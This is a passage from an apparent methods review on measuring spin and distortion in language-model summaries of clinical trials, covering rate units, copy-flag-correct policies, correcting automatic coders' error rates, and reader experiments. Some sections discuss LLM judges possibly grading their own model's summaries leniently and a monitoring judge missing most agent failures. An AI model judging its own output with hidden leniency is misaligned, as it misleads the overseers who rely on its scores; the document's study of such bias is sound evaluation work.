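Even a correct conversion wouldn't make the two rates comparable, because they measure different distortions. An estimated 26 percent of summaries contain at least one unsupported statement. In the 2012 study, 40 percent of abstracts had spin, meaning that their conclusions present the treatment too favorably, often without any unsupported statement. To compare a model with human authors, an evaluator has to code both for the same distortion in the same unit.

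Mixed units are easy to overlook in literature reviews. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. The lowest rate comes from Asgari and colleagues and is counted per sentence. A per-note count of the same data would have been many times higher, so part of a range like this may come from the choice of unit.

The omission rate uses a different denominator. Asgari and colleagues report that 3.45 percent of the 49,590 transcript sentences were omitted. The doctors found 1,712 omissions and 191 unsupported sentences, a ratio of about nine to one, but the percentages suggest a ratio of little more than two to one.

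Padding also lowers sentence rates. A summary with one misleading sentence out of five has a rate of 20 percent, and adding five harmless sentences halves that rate without helping the reader. Document rates are biased against longer summaries, which have more chances to go wrong. *CARE* (2026), which describes a method for flagging errors in medical summaries, sensibly reports labels at both levels and counts a document as a failure if even one unsupported sentence remains unflagged. Spin often lies in what a summary includes or omits, so the document should be the main unit of measurement. Reporting average length as well shows whether a model scored better by writing less.

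### Whether a summarizer should copy, flag or correct

A low introduction rate is good by any standard. Whether a high retention rate is bad depends on what a summary is for. Here are three ways to report the conclusion of the breast cancer abstract:

| Policy | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Copy | The researchers concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole. |
| Flag | The researchers concluded that fulvestrant was at least as effective as anastrozole, but the difference in time to progression was not significant (P = .43), and that alone doesn't show the drugs are equally good. |
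| Correct | The trial did not show that fulvestrant delayed progression longer than anastrozole. |

The argument for copying a text's distortion is that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text contains. Peters and Chin-Yee apply the same standard to scope, and benchmarks mostly do the same. Under the definition in *FaithBench* (2024), if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless contains a hallucination, even though the summary's claim is true.

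This rule has practical advantages. Anyone with the source can check a copied claim, but checking a correction may require the full report and some statistics. A peer reviewer or a lawyer may need to know exactly what the authors claimed. A silent correction would hide that they overclaimed, and it would be false if it began with "the researchers concluded".

The model may also be wrong when it departs from its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), annotators looked up statements that appeared in news summaries but not in the original articles. For one model, 26.9 percent of summaries were faithful and another 7.8 percent were unfaithful but true, so only about one in nine of its unfaithful summaries was true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) proposed separating true additions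 from false ones instead of treating both as errors. Current models know far more than those of 2020, so the old figure is a poor guide to their accuracy. But Liao and colleagues found that they still overcorrect at times when revising computer science papers.

The argument for correcting a source's distortion is that readers need an accurate account of the treatment. A patient wants to know whether a drug works, not how a paper phrased its conclusion, and the 2012 study suggests that spin can lead even trained assessors to overrate a treatment. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists who judged literature summaries wanted them not to repeat "wrong information" from a faulty source, and valued clarifications such as a remark that it was too early for firm conclusions. The group was small, but its comments describe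 what a clinician might reasonably expect from a knowledgeable colleague.

Correcting spin often doesn't require outside knowledge, though much of this debate assumes that it does. The breast cancer abstract contains the hazard ratio, the confidence interval and the P value, so a model can detect from the abstract alone that the conclusion goes too far. If the model replaces the conclusion with one that fits those numbers, its summary departs from one part of the source to agree with another. This is much safer than correcting from memory, and an evaluator should code the two separately. A model with only the abstract can't detect spin that depends on an omitted outcome or a switched primary outcome.

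Training may make models more likely to copy distortion from their sources. Peters and colleagues suggest that developers who try to reduce misinformation by teaching models to trust scientific sources may unintentionally teach them to overrate scientific claims. Such a model would be bad at noticing that a drug's trial report was too optimistic, even if it was good at rejecting rumours about the drug.

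Flagging serves both kinds of reader, because the summary attributes the claim to the authors and also reports the result that undercuts it. A reader who disagrees with the flag can ignore it, which isn't possible with a silent correction. But flags add length, and the flagged sentence above is about three times as long as the copied one. Readers would also soon skip the warnings if a model added one to every conclusion. A flag on a sound conclusion is itself a distortion, because it makes the result look less favourable than it is.

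For summaries of trials, flagging seems the best default. If there is room for only one sentence, it is better to report the primary result than the authors' conclusion. Copying the conclusion without comment is acceptable if the user asks what the authors claimed, provided the summary attributes the claim. A summary that says "Fulvestrant was at least as effective" without mentioning the researchers presents their opinion as fact.

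The evaluator has to choose a policy before scoring, because the same summary can pass under one and fail under another:

| What the summary does | Copy | Flag | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the source's spin, attributed to the authors | pass | fail | fail |
| Repeats it with the contrary result beside it | pass | pass | pass |
| Silently replaces it with a conclusion that fits the results | fail | fail | pass |
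| Adds spin to a source that had none | fail | fail | fail |

The prompt should also state the policy. A model that copies spin when asked only to summarize is doing what many benchmarks reward. If the prompt also asked it to point out conclusions that the results don't support, the same summary would be a failure, and the retention rate would measure how often the model fails in this way.

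## Using automatic coders and correcting for their errors

To tell whether a summary copied a distortion from its source or added it, coders have to read every source and every summary. With 200 trials and five models, each coder has to read 1,200 texts. An automatic coder, a program or language model that applies the codebook instead of a person, could finish them in an afternoon. But its mistakes can push the measured rate of distortion far from the true rate. If people code some of the same texts, an evaluator can measure those mistakes and correct the rate.

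### From separate rules to a single prompt

Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *DeSpin*, presented the first tool for detecting spin. They considered spin too complex for a single yes-or-no classification, so they split the work into small tasks. To detect when an abstract omits the primary outcome, the program extracts that outcome from the registry or the article and checks whether it matches any outcome extracted from the abstract. To detect unjustified claims of equivalence, it looks for statements that two treatments had similar results, such as "as effective as" in the breast cancer abstract. It reports possible spin if the text has no sign that researchers designed the trial to show equivalence.

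The table shows how well the main parts worked. Precision is the share of the program's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the primary outcome | 87% | 90% | 88% |
| Extract the reported outcomes | 81% | 78% | 79% |
| Decide whether two outcomes match | 89% | 91% | 90% |
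| Find claims that treatments are similar | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| Find comparisons within one group | 72% | 91% | 80% |

Errors accumulate over several steps. If each of the first three tasks succeeds at a rate equal to its recall, and failures are independent, all three succeed about 64 percent of the time. Koroleva and colleagues designed the tool to flag suspicious passages for a person to judge.

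In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) tested small general-purpose language models on the matching task without training them for it. A majority vote of three models had an accuracy of 90 percent and an F1 of 78 percent on 2,496 outcome pairs. Models trained for the task had earlier reached an F1 of 87 to 90 percent, but on data that still contained duplicates. The general-purpose models could also generate explanations for their classifications, but about one in ten contained hallucinations.

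These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. The effect of changing the prompt is more informative. When the researchers told the models to reject partly reported outcomes, Llama 3's recall fell from 58 to 33 percent. Its accuracy fell only from 88 to 85 percent, because most pairs didn't match and it classified nearly all of those correctly. In a spin detector, this version would have flagged about two thirds of the correctly reported outcomes as missing. Evaluators should therefore measure missed matches and false matches separately, and do so again after every change to the prompt.

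Larger models can apply a whole definition of spin at once. GPT-4 Turbo, which flagged spin in 43.5 percent of psychiatric trial abstracts, was given a prompt that defined spin and listed its types. To validate the prompt, the researchers tested it four times on each of the 30 cancer abstracts with spin and each of their rewritten versions. GPT-4 Turbo correctly classified all the abstracts with spin and about 91 percent of the rewritten ones, much better than the 67 percent average accuracy Yun and colleagues found across many models. But even a perfect score on 30 abstracts is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 88 percent.

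### A misread conclusion as a sign of spin

Researchers can also look for spin without asking a model about it. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked models whether a trial had met its primary outcome. They reasoned that if a model correctly answers no from the whole abstract but answers yes from the conclusion alone, the conclusion probably contains spin.

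They randomly sampled 250 cancer trials published in seven leading journals between 2005 and 2023. Each trial compared two groups and had one primary outcome. Two researchers independently recorded whether each trial had met that outcome, consulting the full paper or protocol if the abstract was unclear. The two researchers agreed on 243 trials (97.2 percent, kappa about 0.94), and the seven disagreements were simple mistakes. People find it much easier to judge whether a trial met its primary outcome than whether a text contains spin. Of the 250 trials, 146 had met their primary outcome and 104 had not.

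Three OpenAI models then answered the same question from different parts of each abstract. The prompts differed only in the name of the part. Koechli and colleagues did not compare different wordings, and they ran each model once.

| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Methods and conclusion | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Methods, results and conclusion | 90% | 94% | 97% |
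| Title and full abstract | 90% | 93% | 97% |

For ten of the failed trials, o1 said from the conclusion alone that the trial had succeeded, but got it right from the title and abstract. One of the researchers examined these ten conclusions:

- Six didn't mention the primary outcome.
- One reported an improvement in the primary outcome, but only for a subgroup.
- One mentioned primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them.
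- Two stated clearly which treatment was better, but o1 apparently mistook the comparison treatment for the one on trial.

So eight of the ten had a pattern that many readers would call spin. An evaluator could probably avoid the other two errors by telling the model which treatment was experimental.

The method probably misses a lot of spin, though. It flagged fewer than 10 percent of the 104 failed trials, whereas human coders have found spin in about a quarter to two thirds of abstracts of nonsignificant trials. The same researcher also read the conclusions of ten random failed trials that o1 had classified correctly. One conclusion reported the primary outcome only for a subgroup in which the treatment seemed to work. If one in ten of the remaining failed trials had a conclusion like that, the method would have missed about as many as it found. Ten trials are too few for a good estimate,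 and nobody coded all 104 conclusions for spin.

A capable model may also correctly infer from a spun phrase such as "at least as effective" that the trial found no significant difference, and the abstract then goes unflagged. Given only the conclusion, GPT-3.5 Turbo classified about 22 of the failed trials as successes and o1 only about 12, so the signal may weaken as models improve. Models may also have memorized well-known trials from their training data. Koechli and colleagues argue that this matters less for their comparison of conclusions with abstracts, but a model that has memorized a trial's failure could answer correctly from a badly spun conclusion. Recent trials are safer because they are less likely to be in the training data.

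The test is easy to adapt to summaries. A model reads only the summary and says whether the trial met its primary outcome, and the evaluator compares the answer with the known result. The summary that emphasizes fulvestrant's longer responses and omits time to progression would probably lead a model to answer yes. A wrong answer is a good reason for a person to read the summary, though a summary may still contain spin when the model answers correctly.

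### Entailment scores and omitted outcomes

The 1,800 summaries of registry records in *Faithful by Design* offer a rare chance to compare an entailment score with human codes related to spin. They cover 200 trials: 146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized each trial three times, once for healthcare providers, once for patients and once for insurers. The codebook has six codes: factual accuracy, outcome coverage, risks and safety, statistical integrity, and the two closest to spin, unsupported claims and selective reporting.

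An entailment model scored every sentence against the trial record, and a single annotator rated 51 of the summaries. The mean entailment score correlated weakly with the combined human ratings (0.30, interval 0.03 to 0.53) and had practically no correlation with the ratings for unsupported claims (−0.058). Unsupported claims were the most common problem the annotator found, and the one an entailment score should be best at detecting.

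Ratings of selective reporting correlated most strongly with a score for how much a summary contradicts the record (interval 0.22 to 0.66). A high rating means balanced reporting, so unless the researcher reversed one of the scales, the more balanced summaries appeared to contain more contradictions. The study nevertheless presents the correlation as a sign that the score is sensitive to one-sided reporting. Balanced summaries may mention more disappointing results, some of which the program mistakes for contradictions, but this is hard to tell from 51 ratings by one person.

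Like the SummaC score, this score does not measure omissions from a summary. Suppose a summary has four sentences with entailment scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the last sentence reports that the primary outcome showed no significant difference.

| | With the primary result | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entailment score | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| Share of sentences scoring above 0.5 | 75% | 100% |

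Both measures improve when the writer deletes the most important sentence. If that sentence had scored 0.9, deleting it would have lowered the mean, but so would deleting any other sentence that scored 0.9.

The study also tested whether adding related research abstracts to the prompt helped. The share of sentences scoring above 0.5 rose by 0.013 (P < .0001). This is about one more supported sentence in every 77, or one in every ten summaries of this length. The P value is small mainly because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries, and it is probably too small because the test treated nine summaries of the same trial as independent. Nobody rated the new summaries by hand, so the gain is not evidence that they contained less spin.

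### The same judge on two questions

A language-model judge can be as reliable as a person on one question and unreliable on another. In the *RELAY* study, Chan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether summaries reinforced bias and whether the source supported their claims. The judge agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9 percent of 77 claims. The annotators agreed with one another on 86 to 90 percent, so the judge did about as well as a person.

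For bias, the judge agreed with the majority of four annotators on only 60 percent of summaries. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The study doesn't give the number of summaries, and these percentages would fit a sample as small as five. "Bias" here means biased framing of protected groups, which is different from spin. But both require a judgement about the impression a whole text leaves, whereas a claim can be checked against a passage in the source. An evaluator therefore can't take a judge's accuracy at checking claims as evidence that it can detect spin.

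### Correcting a rate for known errors

Two numbers describe the errors of an automatic coder. Sensitivity is the share of distorted texts that it marks as distorted (the same as recall). Specificity is the share of undistorted texts that it correctly leaves unmarked. The observed rate includes both the distorted texts that it catches and its false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true}\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true})\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

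Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language-model judges.

Suppose a coder with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 marks 20 percent of summaries as distorted. The corrected rate is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.8, or 12.5 percent. At that rate, 100 of 800 summaries are distorted. The coder is right about 90 percent of the summaries in each group, so it marks 90 of the 100 distorted ones and 70 of the 700 undistorted ones. That makes 160 marks, or 20 percent of all summaries, and almost half of the marks are false alarms.

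*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, overstatement changes to understatement at a true rate of 50 percent. Raw rates therefore make good and bad summarizers look more alike than they are.

The psychiatric study reported an uncorrected rate of 43.5 percent. Correcting it for a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.91 gives about 38 percent. Even this may be too high, because the specificity was measured on the rewritten abstracts, which may be easier to recognize as clean than ordinary ones. If the specificity on ordinary psychiatric abstracts were 0.8, the corrected rate would be 29 percent.

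The correction fails when a coder finds nothing, because the formula then returns zero or less whatever the true rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions reported no failures in one batch, although its sensitivity to known patterns of failure was only about 0.2. If 5 of 50 summaries were distorted, a judge with that sensitivity would miss all five about a third of the time, so people have to read some of the texts. The same caution applies to the *RELAY* study, where the judge found no bias reinforcement in any summary by GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

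*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. If the observed rate is a share of summaries, the sensitivity must be the share of distorted summaries that the coder marks, not the share of unsupported claims that it catches.

Copied and added spin need separate corrections because the coder's errors affect them differently. If a model adds spin when summarizing 5 percent of clean abstracts, a coder with 0.9 sensitivity and specificity will flag 14 percent of the summaries. If the same coder also classifies the sources, it may wrongly flag a harmless phrase in both an abstract and the summary that repeats it, and the pair will look like copied spin. It is probably best for people to code the 200 sources, which all five models share, and for the automatic coder to code the 1,000 summaries.

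### How many texts people still have to code

To estimate sensitivity, an evaluator needs texts that people have coded as distorted, and to estimate specificity, texts that they have coded as undistorted. Let $p$ be the observed rate among $n$ texts and $\theta$ the corrected rate. Let $s$ be the sensitivity, estimated from $m_1$ distorted texts, and $c$ the specificity, estimated from $m_0$ undistorted ones. Without small-sample adjustments, the standard error given by Lee and colleagues is

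$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{s+c-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}.$$

The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times this. Running the automatic coder on more texts shrinks only the first term under the root. When distortion is rare, the second term is usually the largest, so most of the human effort should go into undistorted texts. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten texts of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

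They also give an example in which about 200 human-labelled items are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. That number is easy to misapply. The corrected rate in the example is zero, and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. With an observed rate of 20 percent, 1,000 summaries and a coder with 0.9 sensitivity and specificity, 200 human-coded texts give these margins:

| How the evaluator uses the 200 human-coded texts | Margin of error |
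|---|---|
| Correction formula, 100 distorted and 100 undistorted | 7.2 points |
| Correction formula, 25 distorted and 175 undistorted | 6.1 points |
| Human codes of a random sample, no automatic coder | 4.6 points |
| Human codes of a random sample, adjusted with the automatic coder | 3.7 points |

The correction formula does worse here than ignoring the automatic coder and reporting the human rate. For the formula to do better, the coder would have to be more accurate or distortion more common. With sensitivity and specificity at 0.95, for example, the margin in the second row falls to 4.2 points.

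The last row uses a method called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it if the automatic coder's results suggest that the sample was unusual:

$$\text{estimate} = h + \lambda\,(a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $h$ is the human rate in the sample, and $a_{\text{sample}}$ and $a_{\text{all}}$ are the automatic coder's rates in the sample and in the large set. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to make the margin as small as possible, and is about 0.46 in this example. If people find distortion in 13 percent of the sample, and the coder marks 21 percent of the sample but 20 percent of the large set, the estimate is 13 + 0.46 × (20 − 21), or about 12.5 percent. For a single model and a single test set, this estimate is the better choice.

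The correction formula lets an evaluator reuse the coder's error rates on a test set with more or less distortion, but only if the coder's errors depend on nothing except whether a text is distorted. If people code 100 texts that the coder marked and 100 that it didn't, the sensitivity will look too high when most texts are unmarked, because the sample contains too few of the distorted texts that the coder missed. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing a random sample or by weighting the two groups by their true sizes.

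All of these methods treat the human codes as correct. If two trained coders disagree on a quarter of abstracts, as they did in the 2010 study of nonsignificant trials, some of the automatic coder's apparent errors are really human errors. Consensus codes reduce this problem but don't remove it.

### When the coder errs more on one model's summaries

Evaluators often want to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them everywhere. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a careful example, used a judge to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar. The judge's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. The researchers computed intervals by resampling whole papers, and an evaluator of summaries should likewise resample whole trials. But the researchers measured the error rates only on pairs involving AI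 reviews, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the rates hold for pairs of human reviews.

This assumption can reverse the result of a comparison between summarizers. Suppose model B's enthusiastic style causes more false alarms. The coder's sensitivity is 0.9 for both models, but its specificity is 0.9 for model A and 0.8 for model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of distortion | 20% | 15% |
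| Observed rate | 26% | 30.5% |
| Corrected with an average specificity of 0.85 | 14.7% | 20.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 20% | 15% |

Model B is better, but the raw rates make it look worse. Correcting both rates with the average specificity widens this false gap from 4.5 to 6 points, because the formula divides the raw gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. A less accurate coder would widen the gap further.

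*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. The table gives sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
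| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences between the two models' answers were small enough to be due to chance. In biology, both judges were far worse at grading Gemma 3's answers. Correcting with shared error rates then made the better model appear worse in one case, with an interval that excluded the true value. In simulations, a shared correction was also sometimes less accurate than no correction.

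Fiedler recommends reporting this measure for each model, with an interval for the difference. If that interval excludes zero, the same error rates can't be used for both models. If it includes zero, the error rates may still differ, especially when few texts have human codes. An evaluator who compares five models therefore needs human-coded summaries from all five, at least until it is clear that the automatic coder's error rates are similar for all of them. As a result, using shared error rates saves much less human coding than it seemed to.

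### Judges and their own output

Such differences could arise if judges favour summaries by their own model or its relatives. A judge's preference for those summaries doesn't prove bias, because they may be better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries written by a language model with summaries assembled from sentences in the source. The judges often preferred the language model's summaries, but the researchers attribute much of this to better coverage and more fluent writing.

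To separate quality from authorship, the researchers had one language model write two equivalent summaries of a text, then labelled one as a language model's work and the other as an older program's. With a simple prompt and no labels, the judges almost never called the two equal. Adding the labels shifted the verdicts, if at all, in the direction the labels suggested, but swapping them hardly moved the verdicts toward the newly favoured summary. In another test, the judges saw swapped labels and then the true ones, and they changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts. Hiding which model wrote a summary is therefore as important for automatic coders as for people.

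Style can influence a judge even when the labels are hidden. When Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one summary in a more confident tone without changing its content, its chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. They also cite *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), which found that model judges penalize expressing uncertainty, while people don't. This is a worse problem for measuring spin than a judge's preference for its own work, because a judge that rewards confidence will tend to favour "fulvestrant is effective" over "the trial did not show a difference, but could not rule one out".

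Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made the effect of a confident tone slightly larger. It worked much better to have the judge first write notes with quotations from the texts, then score the summaries using only those notes. With this procedure, confident wording moved the result by at most 2 points, and judges changed only 5 to 22 percent of verdicts after seeing the true labels. The study did not include repeated runs or confidence intervals, and it tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently. A similar prompt for spin could require the coder, before giving a verdict, to quote the primary result from the reference text, then quote the summary's sentence about it or state that there is none.

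Larger judges need the same scrutiny. In the *RELAY* study, GPT-5.2 gave its highest faithfulness score to its own summaries. They may well have been the most faithful, but Chan and colleagues report the judge's agreement with people only for all 77 claims together, so we can't rule out that it graded its own writing leniently. It would also be easy to infer favoritism where there is none. In Fiedler's biology results, Gemma 4 was much worse at grading answers by its relative Gemma 3 than answers by Qwen, but Mistral Large had the same difficulty, so the gap isn't good evidence that Gemma 4 favors its relative.

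Human codes for each model's summaries can show whether the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose a judge codes its own summaries and another model's, and both models distort 20 percent of their summaries. If the judge's specificity is 0.9 for both models, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for the other model's summaries and only 0.6 for its own, it will report 26 percent for the other model and 20 percent for itself. A judge from a third developer avoids the conflict of interest, but its error rates can still differ between the two models, so it needs the same check.

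## Testing what readers conclude from a summary

Coders can identify spin in a summary, but finding out whether it misleads readers requires testing them. Spin researchers have rarely done this. Of the 35 reports that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, two examined how spin affects readers' interpretation.

The existing experiments share a simple design that also works for model summaries. Researchers prepare two versions of a text about the same study, one with spin and one without. They randomly assign each reader to one version and ask how beneficial the treatment seems, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Because the assignment is random, any difference in average ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the texts.

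### Clinicians reading cancer abstracts

For the SPIIN trial, published in 2014, researchers rewrote the breast cancer abstract and 29 other cancer abstracts to remove the spin. All 30 described trials with nonsignificant results. They also removed titles, authors and journal names and replaced the drug names with "treatment A" and "comparator B", so that readers couldn't rely on what they already thought of a drug.

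The readers were 300 clinicians who had published trials, run them or reviewed French grant applications. Half rated an abstract with spin and half rated one without, so each version had about five readers. None of them knew what the researchers were testing. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, a news report for cancer doctors, gives the average answers:

| Question (0 to 10) | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P |
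|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would treatment A benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | .030 |
| How rigorous was the study? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | .034 |
| How important was it? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | .18 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | .029 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | .061 |

The interval for the first difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The interval's width implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the difference of 0.71 is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. These clinicians were unenthusiastic even after reading the abstracts with spin.

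The clinicians also rated the studies as less rigorous when the abstract contained spin. Some of them probably noticed that something was wrong, yet the treatment still got a higher average rating.

### Patients and students

Spin had a larger effect on patients. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with members of Inspire, a large online community for patients and caregivers. Each experiment had 300 readers and used ten news stories about one type of study, so 15 people read each version of a story.

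| Subject of the news stories | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) | 0.7 |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) | 0.7 |
| Later randomized trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) | 0.9 |

The researchers suggest that clinicians have more practice reading research, that news stories contain more spin than abstracts, and that abstracts give readers numbers to check. The way they chose and rewrote the stories may also have enlarged the effect. They started with the stories that attracted the most attention online, and when several covered the same study, they chose the one with the most spin.

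The rewritten stories also contained new warnings. A story about an animal study, for example, might include the fact that fewer than 1 percent of drugs tested on animals or cells are ever approved for patients. That warning would lower most people's expectations of any drug, however neutral the rest of the story was. So the experiments compare stories with spin to stories with no spin and added warnings, and removing spin alone probably has a smaller effect.

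Of the 80,763 people invited, 900 took part, and more than 80 percent of those 900 were women. This doesn't bias the comparison between the two versions, because people were randomly assigned after agreeing to take part, but the effect could differ in other groups.

Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, varied spin and statistical significance separately. They wrote four versions of an abstract about two invented drugs for back pain, Naranex and Bulofil. Naranex was always better by 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale, but P was .06 in two versions and .04 in the other two. One version of each pair had spin. The 297 readers, 81 percent of them students in health fields, rated their agreement with "Naranex is better than Bulofil" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). These are the median ratings:

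| | Without spin | With spin |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant (P = .06) | 1 | 6 |
| Significant (P = .04) | 7 | 7 |

With spin, readers treated the nonsignificant result almost like a significant one. Spin made no visible difference to ratings of the significant result, but those were already at the top of the scale. Trials with nonsignificant results are therefore the best material for reader tests as well as for coding.

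The rating of 1 is a problem too, because a well-informed reader might have answered 4 or 5. The interval for the nonsignificant result ran from −0.08 to 2.70, so the result favoured Naranex but was inconclusive. The abstract without spin repeated that there was "no statistically significant difference", and most readers apparently took this to mean that Naranex was no better. A text without spin can mislead readers, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that the lowest rating is the most accurate.

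### Language models given the same abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave both versions of the 30 SPIIN abstracts to 22 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first asked whether each abstract contained spin. The average accuracy was 0.67, where guessing would give 0.50. (The paper prints 0.76 in one place, but its averages for the three groups of models work out to 0.67.)

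Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 0.97, followed by GPT-4o Mini at 0.85. Some models gave every abstract the same label. The seven models specialized in medicine averaged 0.63, no better than general-purpose open models, which averaged 0.64.

The models then answered the five SPIIN questions. On average, they rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, nearly five times the clinicians' difference of 0.71. Every model showed a larger difference than the clinicians, from 1.24 for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B. Recognizing spin did little to prevent this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified almost every abstract correctly but still rated the treatment 2.50 points higher when there was spin.

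To see whether the result held outside cancer research, Yun and colleagues added 150 abstracts with spin from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, following the instructions that the human rewriters had used. On this set, detection accuracy fell to 0.60 and the average difference in benefit ratings to 1.99.

Yun and colleagues think the smaller effect probably comes from the automatic rewriting, which may have left some spin in place. The effect may also be smaller because GPT-4o apparently worked only from the abstracts, while the human rewriters had added results from the full reports. The set shows that the effect isn't limited to cancer, but it can't be used to compare models with experts because no people rated these abstracts.

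### Are models more susceptible than experts?

Yun and colleagues conclude that models are "more susceptible to spin" than human experts. The measured gap is large and consistent across models, but spin may not account for all of it.

The two versions of a SPIIN abstract differ in facts as well as wording. For example, the rewritten breast cancer abstract adds the deaths. Another pair concerns a trial that added a second test to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The version with spin emphasizes women with mildly abnormal earlier results. In these women, the combination detected more precancerous changes than colposcopy alone (14.4 percent compared with 11.4, one-sided P = .035). The rewritten version gives the result for all women, 21.8 percent compared with 19.9 (P = .143).

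A careful reader given only one of these texts should judge the test differently depending on which text it was. Part of the models' 3.38 points and part of the clinicians' 0.71 are therefore reasonable responses to the evidence. The added facts alone don't explain the gap between models and clinicians, because both read the same pairs. They could explain some of it if the models paid more attention to the extra results than busy clinicians did.

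Models may also use the scale differently from clinicians. GPT-4o Mini rated the colposcopy test 7 with spin and 3 without. A clinician with the same impression who avoided high scores after reading a single abstract might have answered 4 and 3. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but a different use of the scale can't create a preference for the version with spin.

One way to reduce this problem is to measure the effect of spin against a difference that ought to matter. Jankowski and colleagues' four-way design allows this calculation:

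$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{\text{rating}(\text{nonsignificant, spin}) - \text{rating}(\text{nonsignificant, no spin})}{\text{rating}(\text{significant, no spin}) - \text{rating}(\text{nonsignificant, no spin})}.$$

For their readers, the fraction is (6 − 1) / (7 − 1), or 0.83. If models and clinicians both rated such a set, a tendency to give extreme scores would enlarge both the numerator and the denominator. A trial with a clear benefit would be better for the denominator than one with P = .04, which is practically the same evidence as P = .06. Nobody appears to have made this comparison between models and people.

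The measured effect of spin also depends on who is tested. Spin raised the clinicians' ratings by 7 percent of the scale, the patients' by 17 to 23 percent and the models' by 34 percent. For the students who read about Naranex, the median rose by 83 percent of the scale. The texts and questions differ too much for a ranking, but some human readers clearly respond to spin far more than the SPIIN clinicians did. The results support only the claim that these 22 models changed their ratings more than the 300 experienced clinicians did on the same cancer abstracts. They don't show that a patient would be safer relying on his or her own reading.

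### Prompts that reduce the effect of spin

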